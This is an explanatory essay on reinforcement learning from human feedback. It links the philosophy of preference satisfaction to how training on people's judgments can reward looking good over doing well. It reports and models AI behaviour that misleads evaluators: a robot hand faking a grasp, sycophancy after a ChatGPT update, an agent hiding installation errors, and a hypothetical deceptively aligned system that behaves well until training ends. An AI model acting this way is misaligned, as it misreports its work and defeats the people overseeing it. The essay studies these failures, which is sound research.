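# Apparent and real satisfaction of preferences in systems trained on human judgment

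## How do systems learn what people want, and where can appearance part from fact?

Many AI systems learn from human judgments. People compare, rate or click on a system's outputs, and training adjusts the system to produce more of what they favoured. Developers turned to this method because much of what people want from a machine, such as a helpful answer or a graceful movement, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. Its inherent weakness is that people judge an output by how good it seems to them, which can differ from how good it is.

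In an early case from June 2017, OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, was working with the safety team of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on simulated robots that learned from human comparisons of their behavior. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the human evaluators judge depth. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), Dario Amodei, one of the researchers, cautioned that the results so far covered only very simple environments. But today's chatbots are also trained on human judgments, and the robot hand is a simple example of how such training can reward the appearance of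 success.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the full method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* the same year. First, an evaluator, the person whose judgment supplies the training signal, watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The evaluator can also call the clips equal. If the evaluator cannot compare them, the researchers discard the pair. The contractors who did this work started with a task description of one or two sentences and took an average of three to five seconds per pair.

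The researchers then train a neural network, the reward model, to score pieces of behaviour so that its scores predict which clip the evaluators chose. Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which works by trial and error, adjusts the policy, the network that controls the robot, to collect as much predicted reward as possible. The robot starts by moving at random, and movements with high scores become more frequent. The evaluators then judge new clips, and the cycle repeats.

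Researchers use a reward model because a policy needs far more practice than any person could watch. In these experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the robots and game-playing programs did. To teach a simulated robot a backflip, OpenAI needed about 900 comparisons of very short clips, which took one person less than an hour, while the policy trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience. Nearly all of the training therefore relied on predictions of what a person would prefer, and those predictions were based on the 900 comparisons. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for backflips by hand, which produced a clumsier flip.

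Turning picks into numbers requires an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns each option a value, v, and gives the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(v_A − v_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v_A − v_B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Options of equal value each win half the time. If A has a value of 2 and B a value of 1, the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 raises it to about 0.95. Only the difference matters, so values of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Fitting a reward model means using the formula in reverse, to estimate values from the results of comparisons. If A won 73 times and B 27 times, the best estimate of the difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about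 1.

The formula can be applied to the robot hand with invented numbers. Clip A shows the hand blocking the view, and clip B shows a real attempt that touches the object but fails to lift it. Based on what happened, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1, so an evaluator who could see the whole scene would pick A only 27% of the time. Through the camera, however, A looks like a firm grasp worth 2, and the evaluator picks it 73% of the time. The reward model is trained only on these choices, so it learns a difference of 1 in favour of the blocking hand. More comparisons from the same camera would make this estimate more precise but no more correct. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that evaluators answer at random 10% of the time, which accounts for slips in both directions but not for an error that is always in the same direction.

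Chatbots are trained by much the same logic as robots, but at a different scale. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook revised up to September 2026, treats the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 as the classic recipe. Developers first train a language model to imitate roughly 10,000 good answers. They then fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, and finally run reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score the answers. They usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only for text that resembles what the evaluators saw.

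By 2026, RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers also train models on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and other AI models now supply some of the feedback that once came from people. Lambert notes that outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI feedback in the leading models. An AI judge can also mistake a bad result for a good one, so the balance matters less here than it might seem.

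*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for a separate reward model. It starts from the RLHF objective, reward minus the penalty for drift, and derives the form of the best policy under it. For such a policy, the reward of an answer equals β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model assigned to it, and β is the strength of the penalty. This expression replaces the values in the choice formula, where the extra term cancels because the formula uses only the difference between two answers. Training then raises the probability of the answer that evaluators preferred, relative to the one they rejected, in a single step. This is much simpler to run, but it uses the same comparisons and the same choice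 formula, so an evaluator's mistake goes straight into the policy instead of passing through a reward model first.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons make a larger difference because they change the evidence. Instead of comparing two answers to the same question, a user who is busy with their own affairs rates a single answer. The user knows better than a contractor what they were after, but they also have a stake in hearing certain answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, and that an April 2025 update added thumbs data to the mix. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. The company believed that the changes taken together had weakened its main reward signal, and it acknowledged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

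### What the judgments are evidence of

People leave several kinds of evidence about what they want, and these can conflict. A stated preference is what a person reports wanting, as when a student asks for blunt criticism of an essay. A choice is what the person does when given real options. The same student may keep going back to a reader who praises everything. A rating is a score for a single item, such as four out of five for the comments received. None of the three is a fully reliable guide to what the student wants. The student may ask for blunt criticism out of bravado, return for praise out of weakness, and give a four out of habit.

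In RLHF, a contractor picks the better of two answers for pay and under instructions. The pick is closer to a judgment than a choice, because the contractor does not have to rely on the chosen answer. The judgment is also relative, and Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong. Some early projects lost much of the detail by letting evaluators mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale and then reducing each mark to a win or loss before training, so a strong preference counted as much as a near tie. The layout of the options on the screen also affects what people prefer. Developers can also use behaviour that users did not intend as feedback, such as closing a tab or asking for a new answer, but a user may close a tab because the answer was useless or because it resolved their question.

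Imperfect evidence of what people want does more harm when training optimizes for it than when training only consults it. The popular form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Exam results, for example, are a fairly good measure of what pupils know until schools start to drill for the exam, after which results can rise while knowledge stays the same. Reinforcement learning resembles very thorough drilling because it trains a system to raise its score. Lambert describes how quality and score usually rise together at first, then quality falls while the score keeps rising.

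Two failures can produce that course, and only one concerns people's satisfaction. The reward model may predict the evaluators poorly. Some policies, for instance, have learned to repeat certain rare words because a quirk in the reward model raised the score, although no evaluator would have liked the result. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tested for this in 2022. They split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer appeared in the other's. This test is good at detecting quirks of a single reward model, but it cannot detect the other failure, seen in the robot hand's case, where the reward model predicted the evaluators well and the evaluators were wrong. An error that most evaluators share would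 be in both halves of the data and raise both scores.

### Three places where the gap opens

The evaluator may be wrong about what the system did. Scott Emmons, a researcher at Berkeley, gives an example from his childhood in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (Filan, in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*). When he had to clean the house but wanted to go out and play, he could sweep the debris under the couch, and his parents would see a clean floor. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a paper that Emmons co-wrote, gives a similar example in which an AI assistant tries to install a program and fails. The assistant either lets the error message appear on the screen or redirects it to where the user will never look. A user who takes the absence of an error message as success prefers the second outcome, and training on that preference teaches the assistant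 to hide errors. Something similar is possible whenever a chatbot searches the web, because users rate the answer without having seen the pages that the chatbot read.

Missing information can harm training even when nothing is hidden. Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the Atari game Qbert from human comparisons, and it never got past the first level. They suspected the cause was that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge.

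An evaluator may also see everything and still misjudge the consequences. For example, a pupil whose tutor dictates the homework answers knows exactly what the tutor does, gets full marks every week, and recommends the tutor to friends. The pupil then does badly in the exam. Looking more closely at the tutoring sessions would not have corrected the pupil's mistake unless the pupil also understood how people learn. OpenAI admitted to a failing of this sort in a statement on the April 2025 update, which a user reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

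Finally, the system may change what the evaluator wants. For example, a customer who is content with a three-year-old phone goes into a shop for a charger. The salesman remarks that hardly anyone carries that model now, and an hour later the customer leaves, delighted, with a new phone. They know what they bought and what it cost, and they may still be glad next year. The money was well spent according to the preferences they left with, but wasted according to the ones they arrived with. Deciding which preferences should count requires a theory of what it is to get what one really wants.

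This last case is the hardest to fit into the methods described above because they take the evaluator's values as given. Lambert remarks that human preferences drift constantly, while reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward. Lang and colleagues assume a single evaluator with fixed preferences, so their results on hidden information do not extend to an evaluator whose preferences the system has changed. The remedies for the earlier cases may also fail here. Moving the couch reveals the debris and waiting for the exam reveals the poor tutoring, but the phone's new owner may still not complain after a closer look or a longer wait.

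None of this requires a system with secret aims. Lang and colleagues distinguish their subject from deceptive alignment, a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system leads people to believe that it shares their goals while it plans to take over later. Such a system would need goals of its own and some understanding of its situation, and the robot had neither. It moved at random, one position of the hand happened to win approval, and training made that position more common. Emmons explains in the interview that he and his co-authors deliberately chose a definition of deception that makes no claim about a system's inner reasoning. It covers any behaviour found by trial and error that earns reward by leaving people with worse beliefs. An evaluator with a perfect view would have given the robot no credit for blocking the camera, and training would have eliminated the behaviour. But a system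 with hidden goals could behave impeccably in front of the same evaluator, earn full marks, and stop once training was over.

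## What would count as really getting what one wants?

Whether the customer with the new phone got what they wanted depends on the difference between having a preference satisfied and feeling satisfied, which everyday speech blurs. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, while a person feels satisfied when they believe that it is and are pleased. Suppose a woman leaves her late mother's ring with a jeweller for cleaning and wants the same ring back. If the jeweller hands her a good copy, she feels satisfied but her preference is not satisfied, so the copy has high apparent value to her and low true value. If he hands her the original and she wrongly suspects a copy, her preference is satisfied but she does not feel satisfied.

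### Does it matter if one never finds out?

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, so on their view an undetected copy does the woman no harm. The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) made the best-known argument against them in *The Experience Machine*. He imagined a person floating in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain, while a machine produces whatever experiences they have chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, come out briefly to choose the next two years, and believe while inside that everything is really happening.

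Nozick thought that people would refuse to plug into the experience machine for life, and he gave three reasons. People want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, which he thought someone floating in a tank could not be. They also want contact with a reality that other people did not make. He then imagined a second machine that gives people whatever character they choose and a third that produces real results in the world. He still objected that these machines would live people's lives for them.

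A refusal to enter the experience machine proves less than it first seems to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* lists status quo bias and failures of imagination among the difficulties. A reader may refuse out of attachment to the life they already have, or because they cannot help imagining a power cut. Nozick's 1989 version is less open to this worry because nobody has to give up a familiar life. He asks whether we would wish our children a life of great satisfactions that all rested on deceptions they would never detect. The children's critics and friends would only pretend to admire their work, their partners would have secret affairs, and their own children would detest them. Few people would call this life wonderful. Someone deceived in this way wants to be loved, and feels satisfied because he believes he is.

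Derek Parfit (1984) pinpointed this disagreement in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* with the example of a man who strongly wants other people not to deceive him, is deceived, and never finds out. Preference-Hedonism counts only his preferences about what he can detect by introspection, so it implies that he loses nothing. What Parfit calls the Success Theory counts all of his preferences about his own life, so it implies that he is worse off.

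The words "about his own life" exclude preferences like the one in a case Parfit describes. He imagines meeting a stranger who has what everyone believes is a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. If satisfying any preference made a person's life go better, the recovery would have benefited Parfit, which he finds implausible.

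"Touches" cannot mean "comes to one's notice", because that reading would again support the experience machine. Parfit's example is an exile who can never learn what happens to his children. On the Success Theory, if an avalanche kills one of them, the exile's own life has not gone worse, although he wanted the child to live. If the children's lives go badly because of the upbringing he gave them, his life has gone worse, because he wanted to be a good parent and was not. The distinction is certainly a fine one, and a parent may well reject the verdict on the avalanche.

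The stranger's cure shows that getting what one wanted is different from being better off for it. Suppose Parfit had paid an agent to find the stranger a surgeon, and the agent had kept the money and forged a letter of thanks. The agent would have failed whether or not Parfit's life went worse, because the purpose of the job was the stranger's recovery. Preference satisfaction can therefore be the right test of someone's work even when it is a poor test of the client's welfare.

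### What a preference is about

The world can be as a person wants it only if the want refers to something in the world. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that this reference is surprisingly hard to define. His example is an AI system that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures do not show it, so the person ranks that world level with a peaceful one. A few pictures of other worlds include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. From these rankings, the system may learn that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

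Wentworth models the person as an agent whose picture of the world consists of linked variables. A few are observations, such as the light that reaches the eye. Most are latent, so the agent has to infer them. These include trees, cars and whether a smiling neighbour is happy. The agent places a value u(X) on the latent variables X. Because it cannot observe X, it picks the action with the highest expected value, E[u(X)], according to its beliefs, but it cares about u(X) itself. For example, a donor might assign a value of 1 to each child vaccinated and believe that her gift reached 900 children when it reached 200. Her estimate, E[u(X)], is then 900, while u(X) is 200. A cheerful photograph might raise her estimate to 950 even though no more children were vaccinated.

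The deeper difficulty is that X belongs to the person's picture of the world, which may be wrong. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not merely want to believe that they are. Since there are no ghosts, nothing in the world corresponds to what this person values. An AI system built to help them will take on their mistakes and predict badly if it adopts their picture of the world, but if it uses a more accurate one, the thing they value may not appear in it.

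Wentworth considers asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures. But people cannot foresee all of an action's effects, their beliefs may be wrong, and some actions may not fit their concepts at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted a premodern thinker's. Watching what people do is no better, because most people value the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, and those choices therefore cannot show that they value it.

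The essay offers no solution, but it allows that some cases are easy. The word "tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, which even an alien with very different ideas could recognise. The concepts of an installed program and a grasped object are about as clear, so a false report about either is false on any sensible reading. A preference about ghosts is harder. Someone who learns that ghosts don't exist will probably want something else instead, perhaps that people remember the dead, but their old preference doesn't determine what the new one should be.

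### Which preferences count?

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, a principle he called preference autonomy. He also accepted that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, so he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, including any based on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. These are now often called informed preferences.

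An essay on the web forum LessWrong, co-written by the user crazy88, describes someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it actually holds bleach. Their manifest preference is to drink, but their true preference is to leave the glass alone. Drawing this distinction requires no standard beyond the person's own thirst and their wish to stay alive.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, places Harsanyi in a line of full-information theorists that runs from Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century to John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton in the twentieth. On their theories, what is good for a person depends on what they would want if fully informed. Sobel motivates the idea with two examples in which people's desires don't match what would be good for them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that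 they are incompatible, and the marriage would make her unhappy. Someone else has no desire to eat pineapple because he has never tasted it, but he would love it.

Railton added a refinement, which crazy88 and their co-author explain with a trip to the cinema. A person who wants to see a film should look up the times, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no desire to look them up. The refinement is to ask what the informed self, as a kind of adviser, would want the actual self to want.

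### Who is the informed self?

Brandt described in unusual detail how to produce such a self. According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Brandt called a thing good if a person would desire it after "cognitive psychotherapy", which involves repeatedly and vividly picturing all available information that could affect their desires. Velleman objects that people can picture the same facts in different ways, and that how they picture them affects what they want. Two patients may both know that 90 in 100 people survive an operation, but the one who dwells on the survivors may want it while the one who dwells on the ten funerals may not. Unless one way of picturing the facts is correct, there may be no answer to what the informed patient would want.

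Sobel (1994) called the whole approach unworkable in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. His objections, as crazy88 and their co-author set them out, are most serious when a person has to choose between whole lives. Some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one may spoil a person's judgment of another. The best remedy would be for the informed self to live each life, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life of quiet devotion as one among hundreds is very different from living it, and the process might drive anyone mad. The informed version of a person at 20 may also disagree with the informed version at 60. And a self that has known perfection might see ordinary life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and advise its uninformed counterpart to die.

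Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's informed self may be a stranger to them. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, describes a person who freely points out their friends' faults. The informed self must empathise with the friends to understand fully how this hurts them. The actual person may be incapable of such empathy, and may care no more about an empathetic double's advice than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed double would order. Rosati added that an adviser who could appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness would have to be so changeable that they would have no personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin doubts that she has shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply only to theories on which the informed self knows everything, and that a person who knew all they were capable of knowing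 would still be recognisable.

David Enoch asked why anyone who bases a person's good on their desires should improve those desires first. Charging a watch's battery makes sense because it helps the watch track the time, which does not depend on the watch. But if desires make things good, he argued, there is nothing for better-informed desires to track more accurately. Sobel, whose 1994 paper had attacked full-information theories, answered Enoch in 2009 by comparing information to the precautions in an ice cream tasting. Testers have people cleanse their palates so that they respond to the ice cream and not to their toothpaste, but each person's liking still decides which flavour is their favourite. Sobel argued that information likewise lets desires respond to an option as it really is.

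I think this is a good reason to correct mistakes about the options, but it does not help someone choose between whole lives. *On the limits of idealized values* also lists many ways to idealise, including full information, vivid imagination and negotiation between representatives of different perspectives, and these need not lead to the same answer. This is a bigger problem for larger corrections. Any of these methods would stop the person with the bleach, but there may be no informed answer to whether someone should become a monk or a banker.

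The LessWrong essay replies that a method can help an AI system estimate what someone values without defining it. It suggests simulating many versions of the person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and bargain as a parliament. It concedes that no member would have the experience to compare its own life with all the others.

### Preferences with a history

The phone's new owner may have no regrets a year later, but this is weak evidence that the purchase was good. Parfit imagines an evening when he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Whichever he chose, he would never regret it. If a lack of regret showed that he had chosen the better option, each option would be better than the other. He proposes comparing how strongly he would prefer each option after choosing it.

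Adding up satisfied preferences can also give the wrong answer. Parfit describes an injection that makes a person wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug gives no pleasure, it causes no pain if the doses arrive on time, and the supply will never run out. If the wish not to be an addict counts for minus 500 and each morning's satisfied craving for plus 10, the total reaches plus 10 after 51 mornings and rises by 10 a day from then on. By this arithmetic the injection makes the person better off, which Parfit finds absurd.

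Parfit prefers to count only global preferences, which concern a person's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. An example is an addict's preference never to have started. Parfit rejects the alternative of ignoring any desire that the person would rather not have, because someone in agony would rather not have the desire for the pain to stop, and that desire surely counts.

The addict has acquired an extra want, but people can also stop wanting things because they cannot have them. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster examined these adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Judged by his present preferences, the fox is no worse off without the grapes. But he has those preferences only because he cannot reach the grapes, so his preferences are a poor justification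 for keeping the grapes from him.

Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberate self-discipline, such as a Stoic's effort to want less. The fox in the fable doesn't choose to stop wanting the grapes, and doesn't notice that his preference has changed. One sign of an adaptive preference is that the old wish returns when the obstacle is removed. For example, an employee who has been passed over for promotion four times may say he never wanted to be a manager, then accept at once when offered the job.

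The fox is mistaken about the grapes, and a single bite would correct him. Other adaptive preferences persist even when the person is fully informed. A woman whose family has never let her study may know exactly what a university offers and sincerely not want it. A critic who says she is missing something must appeal either to how she formed this preference or to what is good for her regardless of what she prefers. The first appeal requires care, because nearly all preferences adapt to circumstances, and this need not involve self-deception. For example, a man who goes blind may come to love music more than he ever loved painting.

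### Interests, and the charge of paternalism

In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman argues that preferences are only evidence of welfare, and good evidence only when people are self-interested and well informed. He holds that a preference ranks options by everything the person thinks relevant, including duty and the good of other people. A father who gives his daughter a kidney prefers to give it, and may be worse off afterwards, so welfare cannot consist in satisfying preferences. Hausman's view handles both the stranger on the train and the glass of bleach well. But someone has to judge which preferences are self-interested and well informed, and that is difficult without some prior idea of what is good for people.

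On an objective account of interests, which Parfit calls the Objective List Theory, certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The good things might include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent, and the bad things might include deception, manipulation and the loss of liberty. A Success Theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they do not want it, while an Objective List Theorist thinks its badness explains why they do not want it. Nozick likewise held that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone desires it.

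The two theories differ on Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could do important work in mathematics and still prefers the grass. On the Success Theory, counting could be the better life for him. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), published by the Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies well-being, classifies theories like the Success Theory as subjectivism. It concludes that we should be ready to abandon subjectivism for an objective theory, but doesn't say which one. Anyone who wants to act on an objective theory has to choose one and write the list. Parfit mentions a compromise, in which a good life consists of things such as knowledge and love together with a strong desire for them, and neither is worth much alone.

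One reason to take actual preferences at face value is that someone else would otherwise have to judge what a person really wants, and outsiders usually know less about a person's circumstances than the person does. Anyone who wants to replace other people's views with their own can also claim to know what those people would want if they were informed. Overriding someone's choice for their own good is paternalism, which many people object to even when the choice is a bad one. Harsanyi, who favoured true preferences, admitted that we often lack reliable information about people's manifest preferences, and even more so about their true ones.

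Harsanyi also held that free choice has a value of its own. He was arguing against moral codes that would regulate every minute of the day, but his reasoning extends to this dispute. Suppose one action has an outcome worth W₁, another has a worse outcome worth W₂, and the freedom to choose is worth V. Harsanyi regards the second action as equally permissible if W₂ + V ≥ W₁. If the outcomes are worth 100 and 95 and freedom is worth 8, then 95 + 8 is more than 100, and the person may choose either action. But if the second action is drinking a glass of bleach, no plausible value of V is large enough to make it permissible.

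These arguments are strong on who should decide, but weaker on what is good for people. A shopkeeper who sells cigarettes to a well-informed adult can respect the choice without believing that smoking is good for him. The arguments also don't excuse the jeweller. The woman's actual, unidealised preference was for her mother's ring, so even the firmest opponent of paternalism can object to faked results. Informed selves and objective lists are needed only when people get exactly what they asked for and something still seems to have gone wrong. "Real" satisfaction can therefore mean four different things.

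| Sense of "real" satisfaction | What has to be true | Failure that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in fact | The world is as the person wants it, whatever they believe | False success, as with the copied ring or the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the object |
| Satisfaction of informed preferences | The person gets what they would want with the relevant facts and sound reasoning | A mistaken wish, as with the glass of bleach or the tutor who dictates the answers |
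| Satisfaction of preferences that are the person's own | The person would endorse the way they came to have the preference | Implanted or resigned wants, as with the daily injection or the fox's grapes |
| Service to the person's interests | The person's life goes better by a standard that does not rest on their preferences alone | A poor life that the person wants in full knowledge, as with the man who counts grass |

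## Why does training on people's judgments reward looking good?

An evaluator can reward only what they believe happened. When it is easier to convince the evaluator that a result is good than to produce a good result, training on their judgments teaches a system to be convincing. This can happen even when "real" satisfaction means only that the world is as the person wants it. Lang and colleagues built a mathematical model of the problem that can be used to determine exactly when and how training goes wrong.

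### What the evaluator's choices teach

In the model, a policy π produces a trajectory s, the full sequence of states the world passes through. Each trajectory has a true value, G(s), that includes everything the evaluator cares about, whether or not they can see it. The true value of the policy, J(π), is the average of G over the trajectories it produces.

The evaluator sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file, and several trajectories may leave the same log. From the log they form a belief, B, which gives a probability to each trajectory that might have produced it. They then value the log at the average true value of those trajectories, weighted by probability:

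G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over the possible trajectories s′.

This is the apparent value of the trajectory, and its average over a policy's trajectories is the policy's apparent value, J_obs(π). For example, a homeowner comes back to a freshly plastered wall. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the builder mended the pipe behind it, which is worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that it still leaks, which is worth −20. She values the wall at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, whether or not the pipe still leaks.

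When an evaluator compares two logs, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of each choice, using apparent values in place of true ones. The learning algorithm treats each choice as a judgment of the whole trajectory. If evaluators saw everything, enough comparisons would reveal the true value of every trajectory up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. When they see only logs, the same calculation recovers apparent value instead, as it did with the robot hand. With unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, both RLHF and direct preference optimization therefore produce the policy with the highest apparent value.

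A follow-up paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), attributes the problem to a mismatch between the reward model, which receives whole trajectories in training, and the evaluator, who sees only part of them. An algorithm given the evaluator's beliefs could sometimes correct for them.

In the model, evaluators know that they see only part of what happened, calculate expected values, and make random errors that follow a known formula. These assumptions are generous, as Emmons agreed in the interview with Filan, so the failures below don't depend on careless evaluators. There is some evidence that people's judgments do depend on their beliefs about a system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that priming people with different beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.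 Those beliefs were not about what the agent had done out of sight, however.

The model also leaves out some ways for things to go wrong. *RLHS* (2025) notes that it does not account for what happens to the user after the interaction. Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the world. They set aside the case of an AI system that manages someone's savings and falsely tells them the savings are growing.

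### An installation with hidden errors

The following example and its numbers are invented, but it builds on Lang and colleagues' case of an assistant that hides error messages. An AI agent has to install a program on a user's computer. If it tries openly, it succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user, and a failure, which produces a visible error message, is worth −5 because it leaves a mess. The agent can also set up its attempt so that any error message stays hidden. The user dislikes this, so either outcome is then worth 1 less. If the agent skips the installation, the result is worth 0.

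The user, who is also the evaluator, sees only the log. A success message looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, and the user always scores it at 10. A log that doesn't mention the program could mean a hidden failure, worth −6, or a skipped installation, worth 0. The user gives the hidden failure a probability of q, so such a log looks worth −6q.

An open attempt is worth half of 10 plus half of −5, or 2.5. It also looks worth 2.5, because the user sees whatever happens. An attempt with hidden errors is worth half of 9 plus half of −6, or 1.5, but it looks worth half of 10 plus half of −6q, or 5 − 3q. Hiding errors therefore looks better than working openly whenever q is below 5/6, or about 0.83. A user who thinks a blank log probably conceals a failure may still train the agent to conceal failures.

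Both methods succeed equally often and look the same when they do, so the comparison doesn't depend on the chance of success. The user values a visible failure at −5 and a blank log at −6q. If q is 0.3, the blank log looks worth −1.8, and under the choice formula the user prefers it to the error message 96% of the time. A user who could see everything would prefer the hidden failure only 27% of the time.

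Lang and colleagues subtract the penalty only for hidden failures, which gives the same threshold of 5/6. To test their version, they fitted a reward model to a simulated evaluator's choices and computed the best policy for it. As they varied the evaluator's suspicion and the size of the penalty, the policy switched from hiding errors to working openly exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra in a world with seven possible states, which is much simpler than the setting of a language model working on a real computer.

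### Two ways to look better

The overestimation error of a trajectory, E⁺, is how much its apparent value exceeds its true value, and the underestimation error, E⁻, is how much its true value exceeds its apparent value. Each is zero if there is no such excess. A policy's E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages over its trajectories. When the agent hides errors and q is 0.3, a success looks 1 point better than it is and a failure looks 4.2 points better, for an average overestimation of 2.6. When the agent works openly, both E⁺ and E⁻ are zero.

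Lang and colleagues say a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than those of a reference policy, normally the one with the highest true value. In the example, open work is the reference policy. Hiding errors raises average overestimation error from 0 to 2.6 and apparent value from 2.5 to 4.1, so it counts as deceptive inflation.

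The choice of reference matters because almost any behaviour leaves people ignorant of something. Emmons gives the example of a robot that stands still when it could have read its owner the phone book. The owner would have learned a great deal, but nobody would call the robot deceptive. The definition avoids classing it as deceptive by counting only errors about value and by comparing the robot with a policy that does the job well. One odd consequence, as Filan points out, is that if the best policy happens to mislead people, a policy that misleads them slightly less doesn't count as deceptive. A policy may also count as deceptive because it explains less than a best policy that happens to explain a great deal.

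The other way to look better is to correct an evaluator who underestimates the work. This is harmless unless it makes the work itself worse. A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. Lang and colleagues describe a PhD student who meets their adviser for an hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest for planning, but spends the whole hour on the report. The adviser learns more about the work but has no time left to guide it.

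A small change to the installation example also produces overjustification. Suppose a successful installation normally leaves a blank log, but the agent can turn on detailed logging, which fills the screen with text the user would rather not see. A quiet success is worth 10 and a fully logged one is worth 8. A user who sees a blank log assigns probability d to a quiet success and 1 − d to a skipped installation, which is worth 0. The user therefore values a quiet success at 10d and a logged one at 8, so training favors logging if d is below 0.8. At d = 0.6, the user underestimates a quiet success by 4 points, and logging removes that error but loses 2 points of true value.

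Emmons compares this to a child who carries the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents, who are trying to watch television, can see that he is cleaning. In what economists call costly signalling, people give something up to prove their good qualities. Here the parents bear the loss, while the child rises in their esteem. Emmons regards overjustification more as a drawback of caution than as a danger in its own right, and he sees something hopeful in it, since the same training that rewards deception also rewards keeping people informed. Filan adds that someone designing the next system might be glad of the extra information. If so, G should include the value of that information, and the detailed log might be worth more than 8.

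### Why there is no third way

Let π* be a policy with the highest true value and π_obs a policy with the highest apparent value, and suppose neither is the best by the other measure. Lang and colleagues prove that if each trajectory always produces the same observation, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that the gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation:

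J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π).

The bars denote averages. Moving from π* to π_obs raises apparent value and lowers true value, so the gap on the left side of the equation grows. The right side must grow by the same amount, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. A rise in overestimation along with apparent value is called deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation along with true value is called overjustification.

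This theorem is little more than bookkeeping, but it shows that the list of failures is complete. It does not show how often training goes wrong or how much harm it does. Only the link to RLHF needs the condition on observations. If the same trajectory could randomly produce different logs, the algorithm's calculation would no longer recover apparent value exactly, but the bookkeeping would still hold. Emmons suspects that the same trade-off arises in any process that selects for how good people believe the world to be.

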